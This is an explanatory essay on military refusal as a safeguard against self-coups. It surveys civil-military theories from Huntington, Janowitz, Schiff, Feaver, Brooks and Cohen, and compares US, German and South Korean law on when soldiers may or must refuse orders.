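# Military Refusal and Civil-Military Relations as a Democratic Safeguard

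## What military refusal is and why an executive needs the armed forces

Civil-military relations are the dealings between a country's armed forces, its government and its public. The central problem is that an army strong enough to defend a state is also strong enough to seize it, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "civil-military problematique". *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) gives Feaver's version, in which the armed forces need the strength to do whatever civilians ask and the discipline to do only what civilians have authorized. Democracies answer with civilian control, the principle that elected civilians, not officers, decide policy and the use of force. Officers advise, then carry out the decision even if they think it foolish. Feaver describes this as the civilians' "right to be wrong".

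A military trained to obey whoever holds office can also be dangerous, because an elected leader may order it to act against the constitution. Harig and Ruffa (2021), in *Knocking on the barracks' door*, distinguish militaries that push their way into politics from governments that pull them in, and note that pulling them in often depends on civilian control already working. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, describes this problem in Tunisia, where soldiers obeyed a presidential order to shut the parliament in 2021. One general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have been a step into politics.

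Military refusal is any act, from a private warning to open disobedience, by which officers or soldiers withhold cooperation from an executive's order or plan. The term is narrower than "military dissent", which Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, apply to any effort by military leaders to resist political leaders' initiatives on missions, deployments, resources or organization. Much of that resistance has nothing to do with protecting democracy. Chile's officers, for example, worked with right-wing parties for decades to keep an automatic share of the country's copper revenue. A general could use much the same tactics to resist an illegal order, so tactics alone are a poor guide to whether a refusal helps or harms democracy.

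### Self-coups, military coups and democratic backsliding

In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally tries to keep or expand power by disabling another branch of government or an election. In a military coup, officers illegally try to remove the sitting leader. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze point out in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (2022) that both are organized, illegal and coercive. Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including failed attempts. Over half targeted the legislature or the judiciary, and around 40% explicitly aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office.

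A leader who tries this needs others to enforce it. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reason that a president may have no coercive means at hand, and that because the act exceeds the president's constitutional authority, courts will not enforce it and legislators will not comply voluntarily. Police, party allies, friendly judges or a crowd can help, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues consider the armed forces the most valuable partner, since a leader with military support can also disregard a court ruling or an impeachment vote. How far military backing determines the outcome is an empirical question, and there are few cases to study.

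Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government, works mostly through legal instruments such as a statute passed by a loyal majority, an emergency decree, or a referendum to elect an assembly that will rewrite the constitution. The line between backsliding and self-coups is not sharp. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) distinguishes self-coups from ordinary coups but says they overlap with "incumbent takeovers", in which a sitting leader amasses power in small, quasi-legal steps.

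Self-coups and backsliding differ greatly for an officer. A self-coup that relies on troops requires an order, which someone can refuse, but backsliding may never produce one. Saideman (2025), in *Can Militaries Save Us From Democratic Backsliding?*, concluded that militaries cannot actively reverse backsliding and can at most avoid complicity in it or speeding it up. Lee (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democratic Backsliding*, assigns them more responsibility, saying that any military capable of overthrowing the state is at least complicit when the form of government changes. Lee treats this as true by definition, but it fits a self-coup better than a slow capture of the courts, during which officers may have had no order to refuse. Croissant and Kuehn, in *Beyond the Coup D’état*, allow for both situations by sorting militaries in backsliding democracies into perpetrators, accomplices,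 bystanders and custodians.

The case is harder still when a leader's decision is lawful but threatens democracy. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Prevention of Democratic Backsliding*, Harig (2026) accepts that commanders may sometimes have to contest such decisions, but warns against general rules for disobedience.

### Forms of military refusal and what they cost

Most refusals stop short of defiance. Brooks and Pion-Berlin compare the protests in Tunisia in 2011, Chile in 2019 and the United States in 2020. In none of them does the leader appear to have expressly ordered force against protesters and been refused outright, because the officers had already made their reluctance known by other means. Refusals are therefore hard to count, since a successful one may involve no refused order.

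In the mildest form of refusal, an officer privately tells the leader or the defense minister that a plan is illegal or will fail. The officer usually loses little, perhaps some access or the next promotion, and the leader is free to ignore the warning. Feaver would allow a dissenting senior officer little more than this. According to Blankshain, Feaver accepts speaking up in private deliberations, giving Congress candid advice when members ask for it in sworn testimony, and using those same channels to correct civilians who publicly misstate that advice.

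Public signalling, in which an officer lets the country or the troops know what the military will and will not do, carries more risk. The signal can be slight. In 2019, Chile's president declared that the country was at war with a powerful enemy. The next day the army general Javier Iturriaga remarked that he was not at war with anyone, and the defense minister then instructed troops to stay calm and not fire on protesters. An officer who speaks up risks dismissal. In the United States, the president can remove a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the group of top officers who advise the government, before the member's term ends, and need only notify Congress within five days and explain why, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. The officer also risks looking partisan. Brooks, whom Blankshain cites, warns that officers who believe they are speaking from conscience may not recognize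 the political effect of what they do.

Passive resistance means carrying out an order slowly, partly or not at all without openly refusing it, and the usual method is delay. Officers ask for a detailed legal justification, query the wording, or reinterpret the task. In Ecuador in 2019, the army deployed against mass protests as the president had ordered, but then kept to guarding roads and commercial areas and left most of the repression to the police. Officers risk little by delaying because they can deny doing it, and the delay gives courts and legislators time to act. It does more harm to civilian control, since it works equally well against a lawful policy. Brooks and Pion-Berlin report that in 1999 the US Joint Chiefs took weeks over sending supplies to NATO to frustrate President Clinton's preference for ground operations against Serbia.

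An officer who resigns takes no further part in the matter and makes the reason public, but also ends a career and leaves the post to someone else, quite possibly someone more willing to carry out the order. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) adds that a general or admiral who resigns can no longer speak to the institution or on its behalf. The essay still defends resignation in extreme cases, and distinguishes it from early retirement, which doesn't signal protest. Feaver disagrees, and thinks resignation in protest would do much damage if senior officers came to accept it as normal. Even the threat of resignation can be powerful. In 1914 a British cavalry commander and seventy-five officers threatened to resign rather than enforce Home Rule in Ireland, and the government backed down. The officers had defeated an elected legislature, since Parliament had passed the law.

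In open disobedience, an officer receives an order and refuses it, at the risk of a court-martial. Much then depends on whether the order was lawful. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality would be plain to an ordinary soldier, but most doubtful orders are less clear. Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued in a military journal that an officer must also disobey a legal order if it is immoral, by which he meant likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates without benefits that clearly outweigh the harm. The historian Richard Kohn replied that the US military has no moral autonomy, and called the article an attack on military professionalism. Kohn's objection is stronger against a general who dislikes a war than against one ordered to stop an election count, because the order to stop the count attacks the civilian institutions from which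 the military derives its authority.

In the most extreme form of refusal, a commander threatens to arrest the leader if the plan goes ahead. The commander takes a grave risk, because a leader who survives the confrontation can treat the threat as mutiny or attempted overthrow. The threat also comes close to a military coup. One test is whether the leader loses office. Powell and Thyne (2011) excluded an event from their coup data because the chief executive had remained in power. Another test is whether a civilian body has acted first. In Ecuador in 2005, soldiers escorted the president from the palace after the congress had voted to depose him, which differs from generals deciding alone to remove him.

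An officer's sacrifice also helps others judge an act of dissent, because an officer who gives up a command over an order is harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Don Snider, whose work Blankshain summarizes, lists sacrifice among five things to weigh, along with the gravity of the issue, its relevance to the officer's expertise, the timing, and whether the act fits the officer's past character.

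### The oath

A soldier who swears an oath to a leader breaks it by disobeying any order from that leader. When the oath is to a constitution, the leader's right to command comes from the same document the soldier has sworn to defend. An order to close the legislature then falls outside the leader's authority, and an officer who refuses it can claim to be keeping the oath. Lee describes the US officer's oath as a promise to a form of government, not to an individual. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the same point in November 2020 when he said publicly that American soldiers swear no oath to a king, a tyrant or a dictator.

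Such an oath is useful because it gives officers a ground for refusal other than their own politics, but it does not settle what the constitution requires. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy outlet, says the oath is clearly to the Constitution and not to any individual or administration, but that what this means is open to interpretation. Leaders exploit that ambiguity, as South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, did when he spoke of restoring constitutional order while declaring martial law in 2024. An oath may also include a promise of obedience. In the wording that DomPrep reproduces, members of the US National Guard swear to defend both the federal constitution and their state's, and to obey the orders of both the president and the governor. If any of these conflict, they have to work out which to follow.

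### The US chain of command and the National Guard

The president gives orders for US military operations to the secretary of defense, who passes them to the combatant commanders. These are four-star officers who each lead forces from several services under one broad mission, such as operations in one region of the world. Forces outside the combatant commands answer to the president through the secretary of defense and the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The secretary of defense has used "Secretary of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

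The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is outside this chain of command. Federal law makes the chairman the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary. The chairman outranks every other officer, but Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the chairman from exercising military command over the Joint Chiefs or the armed forces. The chairman may pass orders along and may oversee the combatant commands if the secretary assigns that task, but may not command them. The designers of the Joint Chiefs withheld command after the Second World War because they worried that an integrated military might grow too powerful for civilians to control. Without command authority, the chairman cannot lawfully countermand a president's order and has to rely on advice and persuasion.

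A combatant commander has much more authority. The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* sections empower these officers to employ the forces under them, suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial. A combatant commander who refuses an order therefore withholds troops, and one who accepts it can punish subordinates who refuse. But the statute sets the chain of command "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can lawfully route an order around an officer who is blocking it.

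Command of the National Guard, the part-time force that serves both the states and the federal government, depends on its legal status. There are 54 Guard organizations, one for each state and for Guam, Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and the District of Columbia. Governors command their own, and the president commands the District's, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Guard Civil Support in the District of Columbia* explains. When a state's Guard is federalized, its members serve under Title 10 and command passes from the governor to the president. Under Title 32 the federal government pays and regulates the Guard, but *Our Legal Basis*, from the National Guard Association of the United States, stresses that command stays with the state. A governor can therefore withhold troops that a president wants, but only until they are federalized. The District has no governor who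 could do this.

### Where an unlawful order can stop

An order passes through several people before anyone carries it out, and lawyers may see it early. Grewal argues that officers cannot judge the constitutionality of every order on their own. He recommends that other countries copy the US Defense Department's Office of General Counsel and let both militaries and parliaments refer doubtful orders to a court. A legal objection gives a commander a respectable reason to wait, but it does not stop a leader who is ready to ignore it unless a commander acts on it.

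A top commander's refusal can have the greatest effect because it can keep whole formations in barracks. For this reason, the German research institute GIGA (2025) describes militaries as potential "gatekeepers" of self-coups. But there are few such commanders, and the leader often chooses them. Before declaring martial law, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had put alumni of his high school in key security posts.

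Below them, field officers turn a general instruction into routes, timings and rules for using weapons, which gives them many chances to stall. At the bottom of the chain of command, one soldier who refuses has little effect, so refusal in the ranks requires many soldiers or a small unit at a decisive spot. A soldier on a cordon also may not know what the cordon is for. In South Korea, according to GIGA, some of the troops stalled or refused, while significant parts of the deployed units complied.

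A leader who expects resistance can choose which units and officers to rely on. The planners in Seoul met secretly with the commanders of selected units, and a retired general reportedly recruited serving officers through personal ties and his influence over promotions. Officers elsewhere in the army had no chance to refuse, whatever their view of the constitution, because they were not given the orders.

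## Theories of how civilians control the military

Most theories of civilian control try to explain why armed forces obey unarmed civilians. Samuel Finer, who studied military intervention in politics, thought it strange that such well-organized and well-armed institutions ever stay out of politics. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, quotes Finer but addresses the opposite danger, in which senior officers fear becoming accomplices to an elected leader's attack on the constitution. Maurer, a retired US Army lawyer, finds that the standard theories give those officers little practical guidance.

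The usual way of measuring civilian control also assumes that the danger comes from the generals. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) calls control firm if civilians win most of the time when their preferences diverge from the military's. Friend and Weiner (2022) likewise treat decisions that depart from civilian preferences as a likely sign that civilians are losing control. By that measure, civilian control is firmer when the army obeys a president's order to shut parliament than when it refuses. Desch even counts an assertive legislature as a cause of weaker civilian control, because it dilutes the executive's authority, although he accepts that the US Constitution gives both branches responsibility for the military. He does recognize that obedience does not always produce good outcomes. In his view, Charles de Gaulle was right to break with France's Vichy government in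 1940, but set an unfortunate precedent for later French officers.

### Huntington's bargain

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed objective control, in which civilians secure the military's obedience by giving it autonomy in its own field. He argued that officers given this freedom develop into a profession, with expertise in managing violence, a sense of responsibility to society and a corporate identity. They regard politics as outside their competence, so they stay neutral and willingly obey whichever government is in office. Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* describes the arrangement as a bargain in which officers agree to serve any civilians who hold legitimate authority, whatever their party. Huntington also expected such a military to fight better.

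The alternative is subjective control, in which civilians secure obedience by tying the military to a particular civilian group, party or institution. According to *Democracy at Arms*, an essay on Huntington's book, Huntington expected this to lead to defeat in battle, because it forces officers to defer to civilians on military questions. In a self-coup, officers tied to the president's party would have a reason to help, while those tied to the legislature or a rival party would have a reason to refuse. Objective control avoids this favoritism by having officers serve every government alike, but that could include a government that is breaking the constitution.

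Maurer asks what Huntington's theory would require of a general if the president ordered a domestic use of troops that threatened civil liberties. On a strict reading, the general presumes that the order is lawful, says nothing in public or to Congress about its wisdom, offers the president workable options, and carries out the one the president picks. Huntington did address illegal orders, writing that judges exist to settle disputes over legality and that in any event an officer owes "a considerable presumption of validity" to the politician's opinion. That is not much help in a self-coup, which may be over before any court rules and may target the courts themselves.

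Huntington wrote that professional standards justify disobeying a politician's order if it is militarily absurd and has no political aspect. An officer following this view would have firmer grounds for refusing a senseless order about where to place a battalion than for refusing an order to surround a parliament.

Huntington's theory is also circular, because it defines a professional military partly by its willingness to obey civilians and then uses professionalism to explain why it obeys them. *Agency Theory*, an essay that weighs Huntington's ideas against a later rival, suggests that the theory avoids this problem if officers obey in return for autonomy, but then their obedience depends on civilians respecting that autonomy. Huntington also predicted that the United States could not get through the Cold War safely unless American society became more conservative, like its army. According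 to the essay, the country instead expanded civil rights and social welfare, and won the Cold War.

### Janowitz, Schiff and ties to society

The sociologist Morris Janowitz gave a different reason for obedience in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the line between war and peace was blurring and armies were becoming "constabulary forces" that did less traditional warfighting. Officers in such a force need to understand politics, and they absorb many of the values of the society they serve. They stay loyal to civilian government because they share society's belief in it. Janowitz relied on education and a code of military honor to maintain that belief. Huntington wanted officers to live apart from liberal society because he thought its values would make them worse soldiers.

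Some writers class Janowitz's approach as subjective control, but sharing the values of a whole society is different from loyalty to one party within it. The difference matters in a self-coup because a soldier who has absorbed democratic values has a personal reason not to attack a parliament, and may recognize that the order is wrong without legal advice. This only works if society broadly agrees that the order is wrong. If half the country supports the president, soldiers who resemble the country may split as well.

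There is some evidence of partisanship in the US military. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), by the political scientist Risa Brooks, cites Heidi Urben's 2015–2016 survey of West Point cadets and officers at the National Defense University. In the survey, 44% said their military friends often talked about politics on social media, and 33% had seen military friends post rude comments about the president. Officers have also become more partisan since the 1970s, mostly in favor of the Republican Party. Posting rude comments is much less serious than helping to overturn an election, but such posts suggest that officers bring society's political disputes into the military as well as its values.

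Rebecca Schiff's concordance theory, developed in the 1990s, gives citizens a more direct role. Schiff expects the military to stay out of domestic politics when officers, political leaders and citizens agree on who becomes an officer, how the country makes decisions about the military, how it recruits soldiers, and what style the armed forces adopt. The three groups can reach that agreement with or without the separation Huntington wanted. A president who shuts the legislature would break any agreement about how the country makes decisions, so the theory implies that the military becomes more likely to intervene, though it does not predict on whose side.

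Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, criticized Huntington and Janowitz for relying too heavily on professionalism. Both theories assume that officers submit willingly, whether in return for autonomy or because they share society's values. Neither explains much about what civilians can do from day to day if officers are unwilling to obey.

### Feaver's agency model

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) adapts principal-agent theory, which economists use to study how a person who delegates a job (the principal) gets someone else (the agent) to do it properly. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly 2024) compares the relationship to a homeowner hiring an electrician. In Feaver's version, civilians are the principals and officers are the agents, and he does not assume that the officers will obey.

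An officer "works" by diligently doing what civilians want and "shirks" by doing something else, even energetically. Shirking includes open disobedience, but Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* also lists foot-dragging and press leaks that undercut a policy. An officer can also shirk when advising civilians, by exaggerating the cost of an unwelcome mission. *Agency Theory* compares this to a mechanic who recommends the most expensive repair to a car owner who cannot check.

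Civilians can monitor officers by screening candidates for promotion, ordering audits and inspections, and limiting what officers may decide for themselves, for instance through rules on when to use force. They can also rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report problems. They can offer officers less supervision in return for good performance, or take back authority already delegated to them. Feaver's list of punishments includes closer supervision, budget cuts, dismissal, retirement at a lower rank and court-martial. He also includes extralegal action, from private rebukes to Stalin's purges.

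In Feaver's model, civilians who catch the military shirking may not punish it, because punishing a general can be politically damaging or even dangerous. Other principal-agent models tend to assume that a principal will punish any shirking it detects. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but General Colin Powell kept his post after frustrating President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, treat both generals as clearly insubordinate.

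An officer's choice, in simplified form, comes down to one inequality. The officer shirks when

B > d × p × C

Here B is how much the officer prefers another course to the one civilians ordered, d is the chance that civilians detect the shirking, p is the chance that they punish it once detected, and C is how much the punishment would hurt. Feaver allows for honor, which lowers B because an officer who feels bound to obey gains less from disobeying.

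In an example with invented numbers, a president lawfully orders a general to close a base. The general values keeping the base open at 20 and avoiding dismissal at 100. Delay is easy to disguise, so the chance of detection is 0.5. The president is wary of firing a popular general, so the chance of dismissal after detection is 0.3. The expected punishment for stalling is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100, or 15, which is less than 20, so the general stalls. The defense secretary then demands weekly progress reports, which raise the chance of detection to 0.9 and the expected punishment to 27. That is more than 20, so the general closes the base as ordered.

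### What changes in a self-coup

Suppose the president orders the same general to seal off the legislature. The general believes the order violates the oath and values refusing at 60. The expected punishment is only 27, so the general refuses. But a president who foresees this can dismiss a few hesitant officers as a warning and have a loyal prosecutor ready. If that raises the chance of punishment to 0.9, the expected punishment becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81, and the general seals off the building.

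Close supervision and credible threats made the general carry out a lawful policy, and they have now helped to close the legislature. In the model, obeying this order counts as working and refusing it counts as shirking, even though refusing would have protected democracy.

The other tools of control can serve a self-coup just as well. A leader can fill the senior ranks with officers who have little wish to refuse, and can transfer authority from a reluctant commander to a willing one. Closer monitoring makes passive resistance riskier, because a general who stalls needs to be able to deny it. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect officers who see new technology eroding their autonomy to bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. Officers who can no longer delay unnoticed might similarly put more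 effort into objecting before an order comes.

Doubt about the law also favors the leader, because it gives officers less reason to refuse an order. Ghiotto (2025) explains that a president's legal justification gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness" that officers find hard to overcome. Officers who wrongly judge an order unlawful can face legal, professional and personal consequences.

But a leader must stay in power to carry out these threats. If the general gives the self-coup an even chance of success, the expected punishment falls from 81 to about 40, and refusing is again the better choice. With these numbers, the general refuses unless the chance of success looks higher than about 74%. The possibility of prosecution for taking part in a failed self-coup would raise that threshold. The general's decision also depends on what other commanders seem likely to do, since each refusal makes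 the self-coup less likely to succeed.

Feaver designed the model for everyday control in established democracies, where officers already accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that it can apply more widely, because regional organizations can help punish a disobedient army. The essay cites the Southern African Development Community's intervention in Lesotho in 1998, after a suspected coup, and the African Union's exclusion of Mauritania after the coup of 2005. It acknowledges that the exclusion did not reverse the coup. In principle, outside pressure could also deter officers from joining a self-coup, though both examples concern officers acting against a government.

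Feaver wrote that "foolish working" would serve the republic better than "enlightened shirking". His argument, that civilians have a right to be wrong, is a good one for ordinary policy. Desch adds that voters can replace civilian leaders who make bad decisions, but find it harder to hold generals to account. Neither argument justifies obeying a leader who is cancelling the election in which voters could remove that leader.

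One way to repair the model is to treat the public as the principal. Blankshain describes a chain in which the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. On that view, the president is also an agent, and a president who overturns an election is shirking. An officer who refuses to help would be working for the public. But the public cannot give a general an order, so officers would have to decide for themselves what it wants, and military coup leaders also claim to act for the people.

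Congress is easier to identify as a principal, because the Constitution gives it powers over the military alongside the president's. Scholars have generally thought that officers gain freedom when Congress and the president disagree, by playing one off against the other. Harnly tested this on three disputes involving the US Air Force: retiring the A-10 attack aircraft, creating the Space Force and letting women fly in combat. The Air Force did not reliably gain autonomy. These were ordinary policy disputes in which neither branch was trying to disable the other, so they are weak evidence about a self-coup. But they give some reason to doubt that an objection from Congress would be enough to free a commander to refuse.

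### Brooks's paradoxes

Huntington's ideas still shape how American officers think about their job. Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, wrote that soldiers absorb them starting as junior lieutenants. Brooks argues that these norms can produce the political behavior they are supposed to prevent, weaken civilian control, and make success in war less likely.

Brooks's first paradox is that officers who believe professionals are apolitical by definition may not notice when they are acting politically. She gives resignation in protest as an example. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28% of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to leave in protest if a senior civilian asked for something unwise. By 2013 the figure was 63%. Such a resignation can turn the public against a policy and so limit what an elected leader can do.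 Yet more than a third of the officers whom Gregory Foster surveyed at the National Defense University did not think that mass resignations over an administration's policy would amount to a crisis in civil-military relations.

In the 2013 survey of former senior officers, 23% also said that an officer should resist carrying out an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial. But elected leaders are entitled to give unwise orders, so the answers may be better evidence of a threat to civilian control than of a defense against self-coups.

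Brooks also describes how officers who hold these norms may respond when a president tries to use the military for partisan ends. They may stay silent because answering would seem political, or comply because deferring to civilians seems apolitical. They may also resist in ways the public cannot easily see, by delaying a policy or distorting their advice. In February 2017 President Trump referred to military personnel voting for him in a speech at an air force base, and that July he urged a military audience to lobby Congress for his legislation. Silence after such speeches can make the military look like the president's ally. The Tunisian general who spoke to Grewal reasoned similarly about the order to shut parliament.

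The second paradox is that officers can accept civilian authority and still weaken civilian control. Those who regard autonomy as a professional right see supervision as interference. Brooks cites surveys from 1998 and 2009 in which most officers thought military leaders should insist that civilians follow military judgment on which units to send abroad. Civilians may also come to believe that good leaders leave the military alone. Trump gave commanders wider freedom over air strikes and raids. In Afghanistan, the US command began withholding casualty figures for Afghan forces in October 2017, and in 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. Such secrecy makes it harder for legislators and journalists to learn what the armed forces are doing, which would also help a president preparing to misuse the military.

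The third paradox concerns success in war. Officers who focus on operations can lose sight of their purpose. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded allied forces in Afghanistan, later described himself as a "technician" who needed more troops to meet his operational objectives, and the war itself as the civilians' responsibility. Brooks is concerned with failed strategy, but the same narrow focus would be dangerous in a self-coup, because an officer who considers only how to secure a building, and not why, could competently carry out an operation against a parliament.

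### Cohen and Huntington's defenders

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) rejects the idea of a separate military sphere. As Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* explains, Cohen follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought politics can affect any military action, however small. Cohen therefore argues that civilian leaders should be free to question officers about anything. He calls this an "unequal dialogue" because the civilian has the final say. His models are Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Cohen accepts that politicians are almost always foolish to dictate military action, and he relies on their prudence to judge when to step in.

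Cohen's approach addresses much of Brooks's concern about weak oversight, but it depends heavily on the leader's character. Lincoln's close involvement in military detail helped him win the Civil War, but the same involvement would help a president planning a self-coup choose which units to use. Officers would at least have regular chances to object. But Maurer notes that the unequal dialogue does not help an officer decide what to say to a leader who seems intent on harming constitutional rights.

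Ashbrook Center (2007) defends Huntington but accepts that his theory fits the Cold War badly, that the US military of the late nineteenth century was less isolated than he claimed, and that the line between military and civilian matters is blurry. It blames some of the trouble on his readers, arguing that many officers have wrongly concluded from the book that they may push for particular policies and insist that civilians take their advice. *Democracy at Arms* adds that Huntington's best insights, such as the importance of military subordination and professionalism, hold up without the faulty parts of his model. These are fair replies to some of Brooks's examples. Still, Huntington wrote that professional standards can justify disobeying a politician who meddles in purely military matters, so the officers had some basis for their reading.

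Atkinson (2015), in *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders*, offers a bolder defense that tries to find limits on obedience within Huntington's own theory. He reduces the theory to the principle that the less competent should defer to the more competent. On this principle, officers defer to politicians on the aims of the state because politicians are supposed to understand those aims better. Atkinson argues that the reason for deferring disappears when politicians plainly do not. His extreme case is Hitler, who had legal authority but ignored expert knowledge and led Germany to disaster.

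Making military obedience depend on the competence of civilian leaders is risky, because many generals have thought themselves wiser than the politicians they served. Atkinson himself argues that officers are sometimes better judges of what the state should pursue. Competence also doesn't explain what is wrong with a self-coup, since its leader may be a highly skilled politician.

Huntington's definition of a competent statesman, which Atkinson quotes, provides a better test. It requires a broad awareness of the interests at stake and "the legitimate authority" to make the decision. Even an able president has no legitimate authority to order troops to close the legislature. An officer could refuse on that ground and still carry out a foolish but lawful policy. But the officer would have to judge whether the order was lawful, perhaps within hours and without a court's help, and Huntington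 wanted officers to leave most of that judgment to others.

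## When soldiers must obey, may object and must refuse

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for the US armed forces, soldiers can be punished for disobeying an order only if the order was lawful. Article 90 covers willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, which a court-martial can punish with up to five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge, or with death in time of war. Article 92 covers other failures to obey orders and regulations.

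Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the president's rules for applying the code, an order is lawful if the person giving it has the authority to do so, it relates to military duty, and it does not conflict with the Constitution or federal law. A soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy does not excuse disobeying such an order. Military courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at personal risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

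A soldier who commits a crime under orders can plead obedience as a defense. The defense fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon in the massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, testified that his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unresisting civilians was illegal.

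No article of the code states a duty to refuse. The duty follows from the soldier's own criminal liability for obeying, and the Defense Department's Law of War Manual spells it out for clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. A soldier therefore faces these risks:

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offense | Risks conviction, even if the soldier sincerely believed the order was unlawful |
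| Unlawful, but not plainly so | Has a defense, unless the soldier knew it was unlawful | No offense, if a judge later agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Criminally liable | No offense |

A soldier who doubts an order cannot be sure whether he must obey, may object or must refuse until a judge decides months later. Obeying is therefore safer unless the order is plainly criminal.

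In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, arguing among other things that the deployment was illegal. The military judge ruled that the uniform order was lawful, and that whether the president had acted legally in sending the troops was a political question the court should not answer. New received a bad-conduct discharge, and the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the outcome in 2001. A soldier ordered to close a legislature would have a far better case than New had. Still, anyone who refuses an order because the president lacked the constitutional power to give it runs the risk that a court will decline to consider that argument.

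The ordinary-sense test also works better for battlefield crimes than for self-coups. A soldier told to shoot a prisoner can see what is wrong with the order, but a private on a cordon around a parliament may not know its purpose, and the test excuses a private who guesses wrong. A general who has read the whole plan has much less excuse, so senior commanders have the strongest duty to refuse.

Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, exist partly to reduce this uncertainty. They advise commanders on operations and discipline, and federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with their independent legal advice. But commanders do not have to follow that advice. A judge advocate on a commander's staff works for the service, so a soldier worried about personal liability needs a separate defense lawyer, and a soldier on a cordon at night is unlikely to reach one. The system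 also depends on who holds the senior legal posts, and in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

### Germany's soldier law and South Korea's proposals

West Germany wrote its Soldiers Act in 1956, after the German army, which had sworn unconditional obedience to Hitler, had taken part in his crimes. The act, which still applies, requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and at once. But under Section 11, they may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. Soldiers who obey a criminal order are guilty only if they recognized the crime or if it was obvious from what they knew, which is close to the American rule.

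The United States and Germany differ in how they treat a soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is illegal. In the United States, a sincere belief that the order was illegal is ordinarily no defense. Under Germany's military penal code, a soldier who wrongly thinks an order is criminal goes unpunished for disobeying it if the mistake was unavoidable. If the soldier wrongly thought the order was not binding for some other reason, the court also considers whether the soldier could reasonably have used legal remedies first.

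German courts have also given soldiers more room to refuse orders on grounds of conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military service court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, citing freedom of conscience. Germany's constitution gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. That condition makes the right hard to use early in a self-coup, when the courts and parliament may still be able to act.

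South Korea has debated similar protections since President Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024, when generals complied and some lower-ranking soldiers stalled. Article 25 of its law on military service requires personnel to obey their superiors' official orders. In September 2025, Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back and nine other lawmakers from the ruling bloc introduced an amendment. *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025) reports that soldiers would have to follow only "legitimate orders" and could refuse a "clearly unlawful" one without harm to their careers. Changes to two other articles would require commanders to issue orders in line with the constitution and forbid them to exceed their formal authority.

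The Defense Ministry backed the bill that November and proposed regular teaching on the constitution, with concrete examples of unlawful orders. The government announced a parallel reform for civil servants, whose duty of obedience dates from 1949. The reform would let them refuse an instruction if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was unlawful, a less demanding test than the "clearly unlawful" one for soldiers.

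By June 2026 the military reform was still only a proposal, and the ministry had become more cautious. Opposition lawmakers had objected that soldiers could abuse a right to refuse and disrupt the chain of command. In February the ministry proposed a revised text that would let service members object when they disagreed about an order's legality. *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the ministry told the National Assembly in June that it was considering a two-step system. Soldiers would first object to an order so that it could be assessed, and could then refuse it in specific cases. The ministry was also considering whether to list the kinds of orders that soldiers could refuse, including those connected with an illegal declaration of martial law.

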